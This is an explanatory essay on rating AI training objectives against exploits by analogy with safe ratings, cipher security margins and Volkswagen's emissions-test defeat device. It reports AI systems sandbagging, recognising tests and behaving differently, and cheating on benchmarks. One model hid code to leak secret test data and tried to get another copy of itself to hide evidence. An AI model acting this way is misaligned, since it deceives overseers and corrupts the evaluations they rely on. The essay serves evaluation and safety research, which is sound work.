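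To make the search more aggressive, one variant had the network gather its training data by following the same behaviour it was learning. The crash rate during training rose substantially, but the finished test underestimated the true crash rate, so a tester who judged the search by the number of crashes would have chosen the worse version. To avoid this, the main version rewards the network for reducing the uncertainty of the final estimate and collects data with a separate policy that doesn't change during training.

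Researchers have kept looking for ways to offer such learners more feedback than rare crashes provide. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026), for instance, uses a "risk field" to give dense guidance about danger.

### When a search finds nothing

In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search found no near-collision. Lee and colleagues say that in each case either none was possible from that starting position or the algorithm failed to find one, and that the result doesn't show which. Methods that search for failures generally can't prove that none exist. Formal verification can, by checking a mathematical model of the system exhaustively, but it becomes impractical for large systems, so engineers simplify the model, and the proof is then about the simplified version.

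A random search that finds no exploits limits how common they can be, as the 60,000 clean samples did earlier, but a directed search that finds none does not, because the algorithm may have spent all its tries on a promising route that led nowhere. Jones and colleagues make a similar point about optimizing for bad behaviour in language models. The optimizer can miss a behaviour because it searches the wrong kind of input or stops at a good answer instead of the best one, and it can also find a behaviour so rare that no user would ever encounter it.

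A tester can learn more from a search that finds no real loopholes by planting some beforehand. Suppose a developer hides 20 in an objective, and the attacker finds 18 of them but no real ones. If real loopholes resemble the planted ones, the attacker would miss a real one about 10% of the time. A tester who initially thought there was an even chance of a real loophole should then lower that to about 9%. This estimate is weakest in assuming the resemblance, since developers can only plant kinds of loopholes they have thought of.

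Aircraft and traffic testers also use search only to find failures that chance would eventually produce. Pilots don't try to collide, and the cars in real traffic don't plan crashes, so the testers are right to discount unlikely failures. But the optimizer that pursues an objective in service may itself be a directed search. An exploit that a model produces once in 9,000 attempts can still come to dominate during training, as an earlier section showed, so the developer can't dismiss it for being rare.

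Even so, developers can borrow the weighting method where the load in service is a fixed model that people only sample from. A language model assigns a probability to every text it could write, so a tester could train or instruct one model to cheat, collect its exploits, and calculate how likely the ordinary model is to write each one. Jones and colleagues suggest this kind of importance sampling as a more efficient way to estimate very small probabilities. If the attacker produces an exploit once in ten attempts and the ordinary model would produce it once in ten million, each occurrence gets a weight of one millionth. The tester could then estimate the ordinary model's rate from a handful of samples instead of tens of millions.

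This becomes harder as the text gets longer. An agent that works for hours makes thousands of choices, and each one multiplies the weight by another ratio. The weights can therefore vary enormously, and one or two exploits may determine the whole estimate. The method also needs the probability that the model in service assigns to each exploit, so a developer can use it only for a model that already exists.

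## How security engineers rate strength against a thinking attacker

Aircraft and traffic testers look for failures that would eventually happen by chance. Safe makers and cryptographers expect deliberate attacks, so they rate a product's strength by how much work an attacker must do to defeat it.

### Why random tests miss deliberate attacks

*Programming Satan's Computer*, by the Cambridge computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham (1995), is about cryptographic protocols, very short programs that kept failing. In these protocols, computers exchange about two to five messages to prove who they are and agree on secret keys. They are hard to get right despite being so short. One well-known protocol had a serious flaw that nobody noticed for 12 years, and another, which Needham helped design in 1978, had one that nobody noticed for 17.

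Anderson and Needham explain the 17-year flaw with a trick from postal chess. A beginner can hold their own against two grandmasters at once by playing white against one and black against the other, and relaying each one's moves to the other. An intruder could relay protocol messages between two honest computers in the same way and pose as one of them. Random faults could not have exposed this flaw, because a faulty network loses or garbles messages but doesn't decrypt one, re-encrypt it for a different recipient and send it on at the right moment.

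A British bank made a simpler mistake when it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying the PIN to the account number. It put the PIN there so that cash machines could check it while the bank's mainframes were busy overnight. A criminal with a card encoder changed the account number on his own card to someone else's and withdrew that person's money with his own PIN. Suppose that the bank had tested its machines with worn cards, that wear produced a wrong account number once in 100,000 withdrawals, and that one wrong number in a hundred belonged to a real customer. Money would leave the wrong account once in ten million withdrawals, so a trial of 100,000 withdrawals would have a 99% chance of missing the problem, though the criminal could cause it every time.

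Anderson and Needham call a network under an enemy's control "Satan's computer." An ordinary unreliable machine is Murphy's computer, which Schneier (2001) describes in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* as producing random errors and mistakes.

Designers also often protect the wrong thing. One prepaid electricity meter protected the value stored on each token but not the tariff. People could therefore make tokens with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per unit, which kept the meter running almost forever. Countdown-Code has the same weakness, since its test checks the solution but the agent can edit the test.

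Formal logic helped find many such flaws in security protocols, but it couldn't handle every protocol, and more elaborate versions had mixed success. Where engineers can't prove a product is secure, they have skilled people attack it and record how hard the attack was.

### Minutes of work on a safe

The US testing company UL rates safes by how many minutes they resist attack. Its standard *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011, reaffirmed in 2020) sorts combination-locked safes into classes such as TL-15 and TL-30, where TL stands for "tool" and the number is the net working time in minutes. According to the dealer Safe and Vault Store, the clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, so a real burglary would take much longer.

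Two testers attack the safe, as American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes* explains. They win if they open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole right through the door or front face, according to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*. For TL-30 they have the same tools as for TL-15 but 30 minutes, says American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, which adds that insurers may require a rated safe for some levels of cover. The list of classes in UL (2009) includes these:

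| Class | Tools | Where the testers attack | Net working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | Hand and power tools | Door and front face | 15 minutes |
| TL-30 | Hand and power tools | Door and front face | 30 minutes |
| TL-30X6 | Hand and power tools | Door and body | 30 minutes |
| TRTL-60X6 | The same, plus cutting torches | Door and body | 60 minutes |
| TXTL-60X6 | The same, plus explosives | Door and body | 60 minutes |

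A TL-30 rating does not measure how well a safe resists a torch or an attack through the back. Vault doors have their own classes, from 15 minutes to two hours. The UL text that Lasting Safe reprints excludes burning bars and explosives.

Safe and Vault Store notes that the same group of engineers usually does the tests. This makes safes easier to compare, but the minutes in a safe's rating partly measure that group's skill.

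Safes in these classes are rated only to delay a burglar. The owner needs the safe to hold until help arrives, so a 30-minute safe is strong enough if the alarm brings guards within 15 minutes.

### Unbroken rounds as a margin

The best known attack on a finished cipher would usually take longer than a human lifetime, so cryptographers attack a weakened copy instead. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher, scrambles data by repeating a step called a round 10, 12 or 14 times, depending on whether the key has 128, 192 or 256 bits. Cryptographers remove rounds until they can recover the key faster than by trying every possible one. *Too Much Crypto* (Aumasson, 2019) defines the security margin as the number of rounds specified minus the number known to be insufficient.

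The table shows how quickly the work grows for AES. The last column assumes one processor that does a billion operations a second.

| Rounds | Operations needed | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2^{16.5}$ | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 6 | $2^{44}$ | About 5 hours |
| 7 | $2^{89}$ | About 20 billion years |
| 10 (the full cipher, trying every 128-bit key) | $2^{128}$ | About $10^{22}$ years |

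The seven-round attack also needs $2^{105}$ messages that the key's owner has encrypted at the attacker's request, which is impossible in practice. The full cipher has ten rounds, so the margin is three. The ratio of 10 to 7 is only superficially like an aircraft's safety factor of 1.5, because attacking seven rounds takes about $2^{45}$ times as much work as attacking six.

Aumasson thinks such margins are larger than necessary. Designers enter a new cipher in a competition with plenty of rounds, because an early attack could eliminate it. Nobody has much reason to reduce the number later, even if the attacks stop improving. By 2000 researchers could attack seven rounds of AES with the longer keys, and two decades later the attacks he cites still reached only seven. He proposed 9, 10 and 11 rounds for the three key sizes, which would make AES 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. He also proposed 8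 rounds instead of 20 for the cipher ChaCha, and 10 instead of 24 for the hash function SHA-3.

He also wants to grade attacks by how practical they would be to carry out. He would call a cipher "attacked" if someone finds a shortcut that is still impossible in practice, such as $2^{220}$ operations against a 256-bit key. The cipher is "wounded" at about $2^{100}$ operations, where further progress could make the attack practical, and "broken" at about $2^{80}$. Ten billion processors, each trying ten billion keys a second, would need about 400 years for $2^{100}$ tries and about three and a half hours for $2^{80}$.

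In *6 years after too much crypto* (2025), Aumasson reported that all his proposals had held up. His proposal of eight rounds for ChaCha came closest to failing. Between his two reviews, the work needed to attack seven rounds fell from $2^{238}$ to $2^{148}$, and the work needed to attack six fell from $2^{127}$ to $2^{57}$. Nobody had published an attack on eight rounds, but Daniel Bernstein, who designed ChaCha, considers eight too risky.

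In July 2026 Anthropic reported attacks by its AI model Claude Mythos Preview on several weakened ciphers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a speed-up of 200 to 800 times in attacking seven-round AES, which left the margin at three rounds. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog Cryptography Engineering, calls this a small increment and points out that nobody can run the attack to confirm the speed-up.

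LEA, a less famous cipher for small devices, was weakened far more. It has 24 rounds, and the best previous attack on 13 of them needed $2^{86}$ units of work. Anthropic says the new attack runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, though the company has not finished studying it. Attackers could break no more rounds in theory than before, but they could now break 13 in practice.

Aumasson's case therefore seems strong for AES, which cryptographers have examined more than almost any other cipher. A wide security margin on a little-studied cipher may mostly reflect how few people have tried to break it.

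Aumasson adds that the cipher is rarely the weakest part of a system. An attacker can find or buy a software flaw that exposes the keys for far less than $2^{90}$ operations would cost. The margin in rounds measures only the cipher's strength, much as a TL-30 rating covers only the front of a safe.

### Eleven years of scrutiny and one hour

Governments choose ciphers through public competitions, in which anyone may attack the candidates. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for methods that would resist quantum computers. NIST's *HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection* reports the choice that ended that phase. In 2022, before that phase ended, NIST also called for additional digital signature schemes, which prove who sent a message. In *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* (2025), NIST's Yi-Kai Liu encouraged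 people to attack these candidates and look for errors in their security proofs.

One candidate in the main competition, SIKE, used a method that David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed in 2011. It advanced to the fourth round on 5 July 2022. At the end of that month, Castryck and Decru broke its smallest standard version in about an hour on a single processor core, using the attack described in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*. The attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Kani was surprised, since his problem "had nothing to do with cryptography," according to Interesting Engineering's *Decades-old math theorem cracks US government encryption algorithm*.

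SIKE's safety margin came from larger keys, which gave almost no protection against the Castryck-Decru attack. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) gives times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours to break the three larger versions. The best general attack known until then took a number of steps proportional to the fourth root of a large prime number $p$, according to a talk by Castryck and Decru (2023). The prime was 434 bits long in the smallest version and 751 in the largest, so the largest should have been about $2^{79}$ times harder to break than the smallest, but it was only about 20 times harder.

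The new attack took under five minutes to solve a smaller SIKE puzzle for which Microsoft had offered $50,000. Jao called the result legitimate and "very impressive" in *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022), on NIST's mailing list. He mentioned a change to SIKE that might block the attack but warned that attacks only get better.

The signature scheme HAWK lost less of its strength. NIST advanced it to the third round in May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round*, 2026). NIST had also warned that HAWK relied on relatively new security assumptions (quoted in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, 2026). Ten weeks after HAWK advanced, Anthropic published an attack that Mythos had found in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The table uses the figures in GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja złamała szyfr w 60 godzin*, a Polish news report.

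| Version | Work to break it, earlier estimate | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small version for practice attacks | $2^{64}$ | $2^{38}$ |
| HAWK-512 | $2^{150}$ | $2^{108}$ |
| HAWK-1024 | $2^{288}$ | $2^{182}$ |

Larger keys still help HAWK, so its designers could have restored its strength by doubling them, but HAWK would have lost the compactness that was its main attraction. They withdrew it about 17 hours after the attack became public, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026). Green notes that the attack used no new mathematics. Mythos applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, which suggests that two years of expert review had left much untried.

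### Expert hours for AI safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has begun to report the strength of AI safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, as the time attackers need to get past them. Its testers try to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to find one for two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), the institute's Xander Davies gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours.

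The figure depends on what the attacker wants. Davies puts it at about 5 hours for help with biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a model needs a separate rating for each type of request, just as a safe needs one for each set of tools. The testers eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tried. Davies also reports that a model's general ability predicts little about its resistance ($R^2$ of 0.097), and attributes gains in resistance to the work developers put into safeguards.

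### What a rating for an objective would promise

All these ratings state the effort of a particular type of attacker at a particular date, but they support different conclusions. A TL-30 safe withstood two testers for 30 minutes, so another pair with the same skill and tools would probably need at least that long. Seven hours is how long one team took to succeed, and a better team might need less. The $2^{64}$ for HAWK-256 was likewise the work required by the best known attack, and it fell by a factor of 67 million when somebody found a better one.

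An objective could be rated in the same form. Rajan's results are close to such a rating. Claude Sonnet 5.5, told to cheat and given three runs, got a deviating patch past the tests on 35 of 49 tasks. A developer would add how much computing each run used, the tools and files the attacker could use, and the date. The record should also include failed attacks and the effort spent on them, because they are the only evidence that an objective holds for at least a given time. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that cryptographers are starting to ask AI companies for the same information.

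An objective's rating would be less durable than a cipher's because it would measure something different. A cipher's rating is the work needed to carry out the best known attack, which can stay enormous after everyone has read how the attack works. An exploit on an objective often takes a lot of work to find and almost none to repeat. Once somebody publishes the Django patch, any model can submit it, so the rating has to be the work needed to find an exploit. The institute's jailbreak hours also measure this.

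Finding something takes less work as the searchers improve. According to Anthropic, language models went within a year from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that years of expert review had missed. An objective that took attackers a month to break in 2025 might take an afternoon in 2026. The change between two models in Rajan's audit is a small example.

Cipher designers can easily prepare for a faster attacker. Each additional bit of key doubles the work of trying every key, so 20 more bits cancel out a millionfold gain in speed. Nobody has found anything that does this for AI objectives. One more test may catch another type of bad patch, but if the agent can access the grading program, a thousand more tests would not help, just as larger keys would not have saved SIKE from the attack that broke it.

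Developers might borrow the idea of rounds by giving a scorer several independent checks and removing them one at a time until their best attacker succeeds. If the attacker can beat any four checks but never five, a scorer with eight has a margin of four. This margin would be meaningful only if the checks fail separately. Cryptographers can learn about a ten-round cipher by attacking a seven-round version, partly because the rounds are all alike and each works on the output of the last. Checks on an objective may share a weak point, such as a file that all of them read.

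None of these ratings covers an attack that the raters did not think of. Cryptographers therefore re-rate ciphers whenever new tools appear. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes CryptanalysisBench, a set of ciphers that people can use to attack new designs with language models before deployment. A developer could likewise re-rate an objective whenever a stronger model comes out, and treat every earlier rating as expired. The objective would still have no current rating between the stronger model's release and the new test.

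Owners of safes cover such gaps with guards. The equivalent for an AI objective is a person who reads the agents' work often enough to catch an exploit before it spreads, which is hard because the agents work so fast. If the attacker assumed in the rating needs about 1,000 attempts to find an exploit, and a training run makes 10,000 attempts an hour, the exploit should appear after about six minutes. A daily review would come far too late, so the developer would have to stop the run automatically when scores jumped, or allow fewer attempts between reviews.

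Cryptographers also prepare to replace a cipher quickly. In late November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards. The attack has no practical use because it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). A group of cryptographers still recommended combining schemes based on different mathematics and building systems that let one scheme be swapped for another.

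For an AI objective, this would mean scoring the same work in two unrelated ways and keeping a replacement ready. HAWK's withdrawal caused no disruption because nobody had deployed it. A developer can replace a test suite just as quickly, but a model already trained on the old suite keeps the habits it learned from it.

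## When the optimizer under test reacts to the test

A hydraulic press applies whatever force its operator sets. An AI agent used to stress an objective is less dependable. It may search for exploits with less effort than it could, or recognize the test and behave differently than it would in service. It may also exploit the equipment around the test, such as the logs, instead of the objective. In 2015, regulators found a similar problem in Volkswagen diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and turned on full emissions controls only during them.

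### How Volkswagen's software passed the emissions test

Carmakers selling in the United States certify the emissions of new models in a laboratory, where the car drives a fixed cycle of speeds on rollers. From the 2009 model year on, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected this test. The software checked steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. When these matched the official test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. A reported 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software, according to the Congressional Research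 Service.

The discovery came from road measurements. A nonprofit group had heard that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted far more in use, and it hired researchers at West Virginia University to check. They fitted portable analysers to three diesel cars and drove them over five Californian routes, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*).

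| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the laboratory cycle | Nitrogen oxides on the five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| A | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested in the laboratory | Within the limit, except about 10 times on hills |

The laboratory's cold start could not explain the gap, because the engines were already warm on the road, which should have lowered their emissions. The researchers also drove car B nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but stayed under it on flat stretches at a steady motorway speed, so a short road test on a flat motorway might have missed the problem.

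Volkswagen at first blamed a software fault that a voluntary recall could fix. The EPA issued its notice in September 2015, six years after the first affected model year.

A week later Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, warned manufacturers that the EPA might add tests under any conditions that drivers could reasonably be expected to meet. The letter doesn't list those conditions, which makes it hard to program a car to detect them. The EPA also tested every 2015 and 2016 diesel model on the US market, and by November it had alleged a second set of defeat devices, in Volkswagen's larger engines.

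The European Union made a road test compulsory for new models from September 2017. *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), a brief from the European Commission's own Joint Research Centre, says that work on the test began in 2007, well before the scandal. The rules first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, to allow for measurement error, but now allow only 1.1 times. The Centre has tested 117 cars on the road. Most diesels approved under the old rules emitted far more than their limits of 0.18 or 0.08 grams per kilometre, and some emitted several grams. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met their road limits.

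In the Volkswagen case the specimen reacted to the test, but when an agent attacks an objective, the agent is the load, and the load reacts. It is as if a press could distinguish a sample beam from a bridge and push less hard on the sample. The tester would then record the beam as strong because the press had applied less force.

### Three reactions and the errors they cause

Held-back effort means the agent applies less optimization pressure than it can. Test recognition means the agent can tell a test from service and behaves differently in the two. Tampering means the agent acts on the test equipment instead of the specimen.

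An objective's scorer is part of the specimen, so an agent that rewrites the scorer has found an exploit, and the test is meant to find exploits. The agent is tampering only when it interferes with something the testers added, such as the logs, the barriers that confine it, or the independent check that separates honest successes from exploits.

| Reaction | When the objective looks safer than it is | When the objective looks worse than it is |
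|---|---|---|
| Held-back effort | The agent leaves exploits unfound | The agent also holds back on honest work, so tasks seem too hard to solve without cheating |
| Test recognition | The agent behaves well only while tested | The agent cheats because it takes the task for a simulation in which nothing is at stake |
| Tampering | The agent hides exploits from the record | The agent gets in through a hole that exists only in the test equipment |

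The left-hand column is the more dangerous one, since a developer who rejects a sound objective loses only time.

### Agents that don't try

The measured exploit rate is the share of tasks the agent tries to exploit multiplied by its success rate on those tasks. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 had obeyed Rajan's order to cheat on only two tasks in five, it would have exploited about 23% of all the tasks in his audit, hardly more than the older Sonnet 4. Anyone comparing the two models would have concluded that the objective was no easier to exploit than before. Forecasts from one model generation to the next would be wrong in the same way.

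An agent can hold back for ordinary reasons. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions influences how often a model cheats, so a tester who writes "solve this properly" may unintentionally lower the load. Researchers also recognize deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, as a risk in tests of ability. A tester who sees only the final cheating rate can't distinguish sandbagging from obedience.

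The planted loopholes used earlier to estimate how many exploits an attacker misses also help expose weak effort. An agent that finds 3 of 20 planted loopholes but seems able to find 18 is probably not trying. However, an agent that recognizes the planted loopholes could report only those.

### Agents that recognize a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. Each model answered up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that identified it as a test. They then calculated each model's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives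 0.5. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. At each of the three companies whose closed models they tested, the newest model scored highest.

How much these scores could distort a test depends on how the agent uses them. Suppose its scores for tests and for real jobs follow two bell curves of equal width, and the agent cheats only when a score falls below a threshold. The table shows the share of opportunities in which it cheats, for a threshold midway between the curves and for a cautious threshold at which it cheats in only one test in a hundred.

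| AUROC | Midway line: in tests | Midway line: in real jobs | Cautious line: in tests | Cautious line: in real jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 31% | 69% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.89 | 19% | 81% | 1% | 28% |

At an AUROC of 0.89, the test understates the cheating about fourfold with the midway line and 28-fold with the cautious one. An agent that passes up most of its real opportunities to cheat can therefore cause an error nearly as large as Volkswagen's software did, even if it recognizes tests less reliably.

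There is no evidence that current models follow such a rule. Li and colleagues measured how well models can recognize a test when asked. They treat the result as an upper limit on how well models do so unprompted, because a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to notice one on its own. That argument assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The measurement is itself a test, so a model could deliberately underperform on it too.

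The numbers also have biases that could go either way. All the models rated transcripts written by Claude as more like real use than those written by other models, and the identity of the writer accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. The wording of the questions also mattered. For transcripts from SWE-bench, the family of coding tasks that Rajan's audit draws on, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that the motive was to measure performance, but when asked where the same transcripts came from, it usually said they came from a test.

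Some models say unprompted that they suspect they are being tested. According to Li and colleagues, the evaluation group Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model voiced such suspicions too often for the tests to be reliable. These remarks set only a lower limit on how often models suspect a test, since models that don't write out their reasoning voice such suspicions less than 1% of the time but may still have them.

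It is harder to show that recognising a test changes what a model does. The best evidence comes from experiments in which several teams strengthened or suppressed the internal signals associated with awareness of being tested, and safety-relevant behaviour changed as a result.

### Agents that work on the test equipment

METR's time-horizon tasks are test equipment for measuring a model's ability. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the environment or using a forbidden strategy to score better. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in ways that a fixed load could not. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. The table shows the uncertainty in METR's three estimates of the model's time horizon, which depend on how METR counts the cheating attempts.

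| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so it was not a neutral choice. Counting those attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have solved the tasks honestly, which may be false. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots.

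A rating for an objective would have the same uncertainty. A developer who approves an objective for agents with time horizons up to 40 hours can't tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol is within that limit. METR turned to benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-run trend, which suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. Testers should likewise measure a load's strength in more than one way.

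In its August 2026 investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer.

### When the cheating stops

METR found some comfort in GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour. It argued that if OpenAI's monitoring could catch cheating and attempts to conceal it, it would probably catch something worse. METR would worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence.

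Repeated testing can leave a model with flaws that the tests miss, even if the model isn't trying to hide them. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes testing a model with about half a dozen largely independent methods and retraining it from an earlier point whenever one of them raises an alarm. The essay acknowledges that each round selects slightly for models that the tests can't catch.

Suppose a test catches nine out of ten models that would cheat in service and passes every honest one, and the developer retrains until a model passes. If one retrained model in ten is a cheat, about 1% of the models that pass are cheats, but if nine in ten are, the figure is 47%. Passing takes about one round on average in the first case and about five in the second, so a pass after many failures is much weaker evidence of honesty than a pass at the first attempt. These figures assume that retraining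 doesn't teach the model to evade the test. If it does, more of the models that pass would be cheats.

### Tests that resemble service

Europe's road tests show what a more realistic test can achieve and where it falls short. According to DieselNet's guide to the rules, *EU*, a trip counts only if it stays within limits on factors such as driving dynamics and altitude gain. The limits have a good purpose, which is to stop testers from forcing a pass or a failure by driving in an extreme way (European Commission, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646*, 2016). But they also mean the test doesn't show how a car behaves outside them.

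Developers can build realistic tests from records of real use. OpenAI researchers proposed removing the last reply from a real conversation and letting the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that this doesn't remove the bias from the original writer. Even after the tested model rewrote the last nine messages, the original writer's identity explained a similar share of the variation in scores. A realistic test also can't give an agent a real chance to do lasting harm, or reproduce the jobs that next year's agents will do.

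Realism matters less when the tester tells the agent to cheat. Rajan told his models what he wanted, so recognizing the test gave them no obvious reason to behave better. Such a test depends entirely on how hard the agent tries to cheat, whereas a test without that instruction depends on the agent not noticing that it is being tested.

The closest equivalent to the West Virginia measurements is to check a random sample of finished jobs and compare the exploit rate with the rate in tests. If the test found exploits in 1% of jobs and the true rate in service is 4%, a check of 300 jobs should find about 12, instead of the 3 expected from the test. Each job takes a lot of work to check because an exploit looks like a success. The check also comes after the objective is in use, so it doesn't help against irreversible damage, and it covers only agents that already exist.

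### Several attackers, and search without a motive

Using several different agents helps if they hold back independently. If each of three agents attacks a given task 40% of the time and always succeeds when it tries, at least one will succeed 78% of the time. If all three hold back for the same reason, such as similar training, the figure stays at 40%. Variety gives less protection against test recognition, since all 12 models in Li and colleagues' study recognized tests at well above chance. But the models did not always rely on the same clues. On one set of office tasks, GPT-5.4 more often judged by the work itself, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more weight to explicit signs of a test. A disguise that works on one model may therefore fail on another.

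A procedure that draws many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one works the same way in a test as in service, but the model that writes the answers might produce fewer exploits when it recognizes a test. Suppose that exploits make up one in 1,000 of its answers in service, as in the first sampling example, but only one in 100,000 in the test. With 1,000 samples, the chance of selecting an exploit is 63% in service and 1% in the test. Drawing 100,000 samples in the test raises the chance there to 63%, but no number of samples would help if the rate in the test were zero.

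Reinforcement learning also works against held-back effort, because it strengthens whatever behavior scores highest, but it too needs the agent to try the exploit at least occasionally. A search that uses no language model, such as one that makes random changes to a program, avoids the problem completely but will rarely find an exploit that takes several skilled steps.

Blind search is also a useful check on the skilled attacker. An agent told to cheat should find at least as many exploits as a tester gets by sampling answers from the same model, given similar computing time. If it finds fewer, it is either searching badly or not trying. Even if it finds as many, it may be withholding exploits that only a skilled attacker could find.
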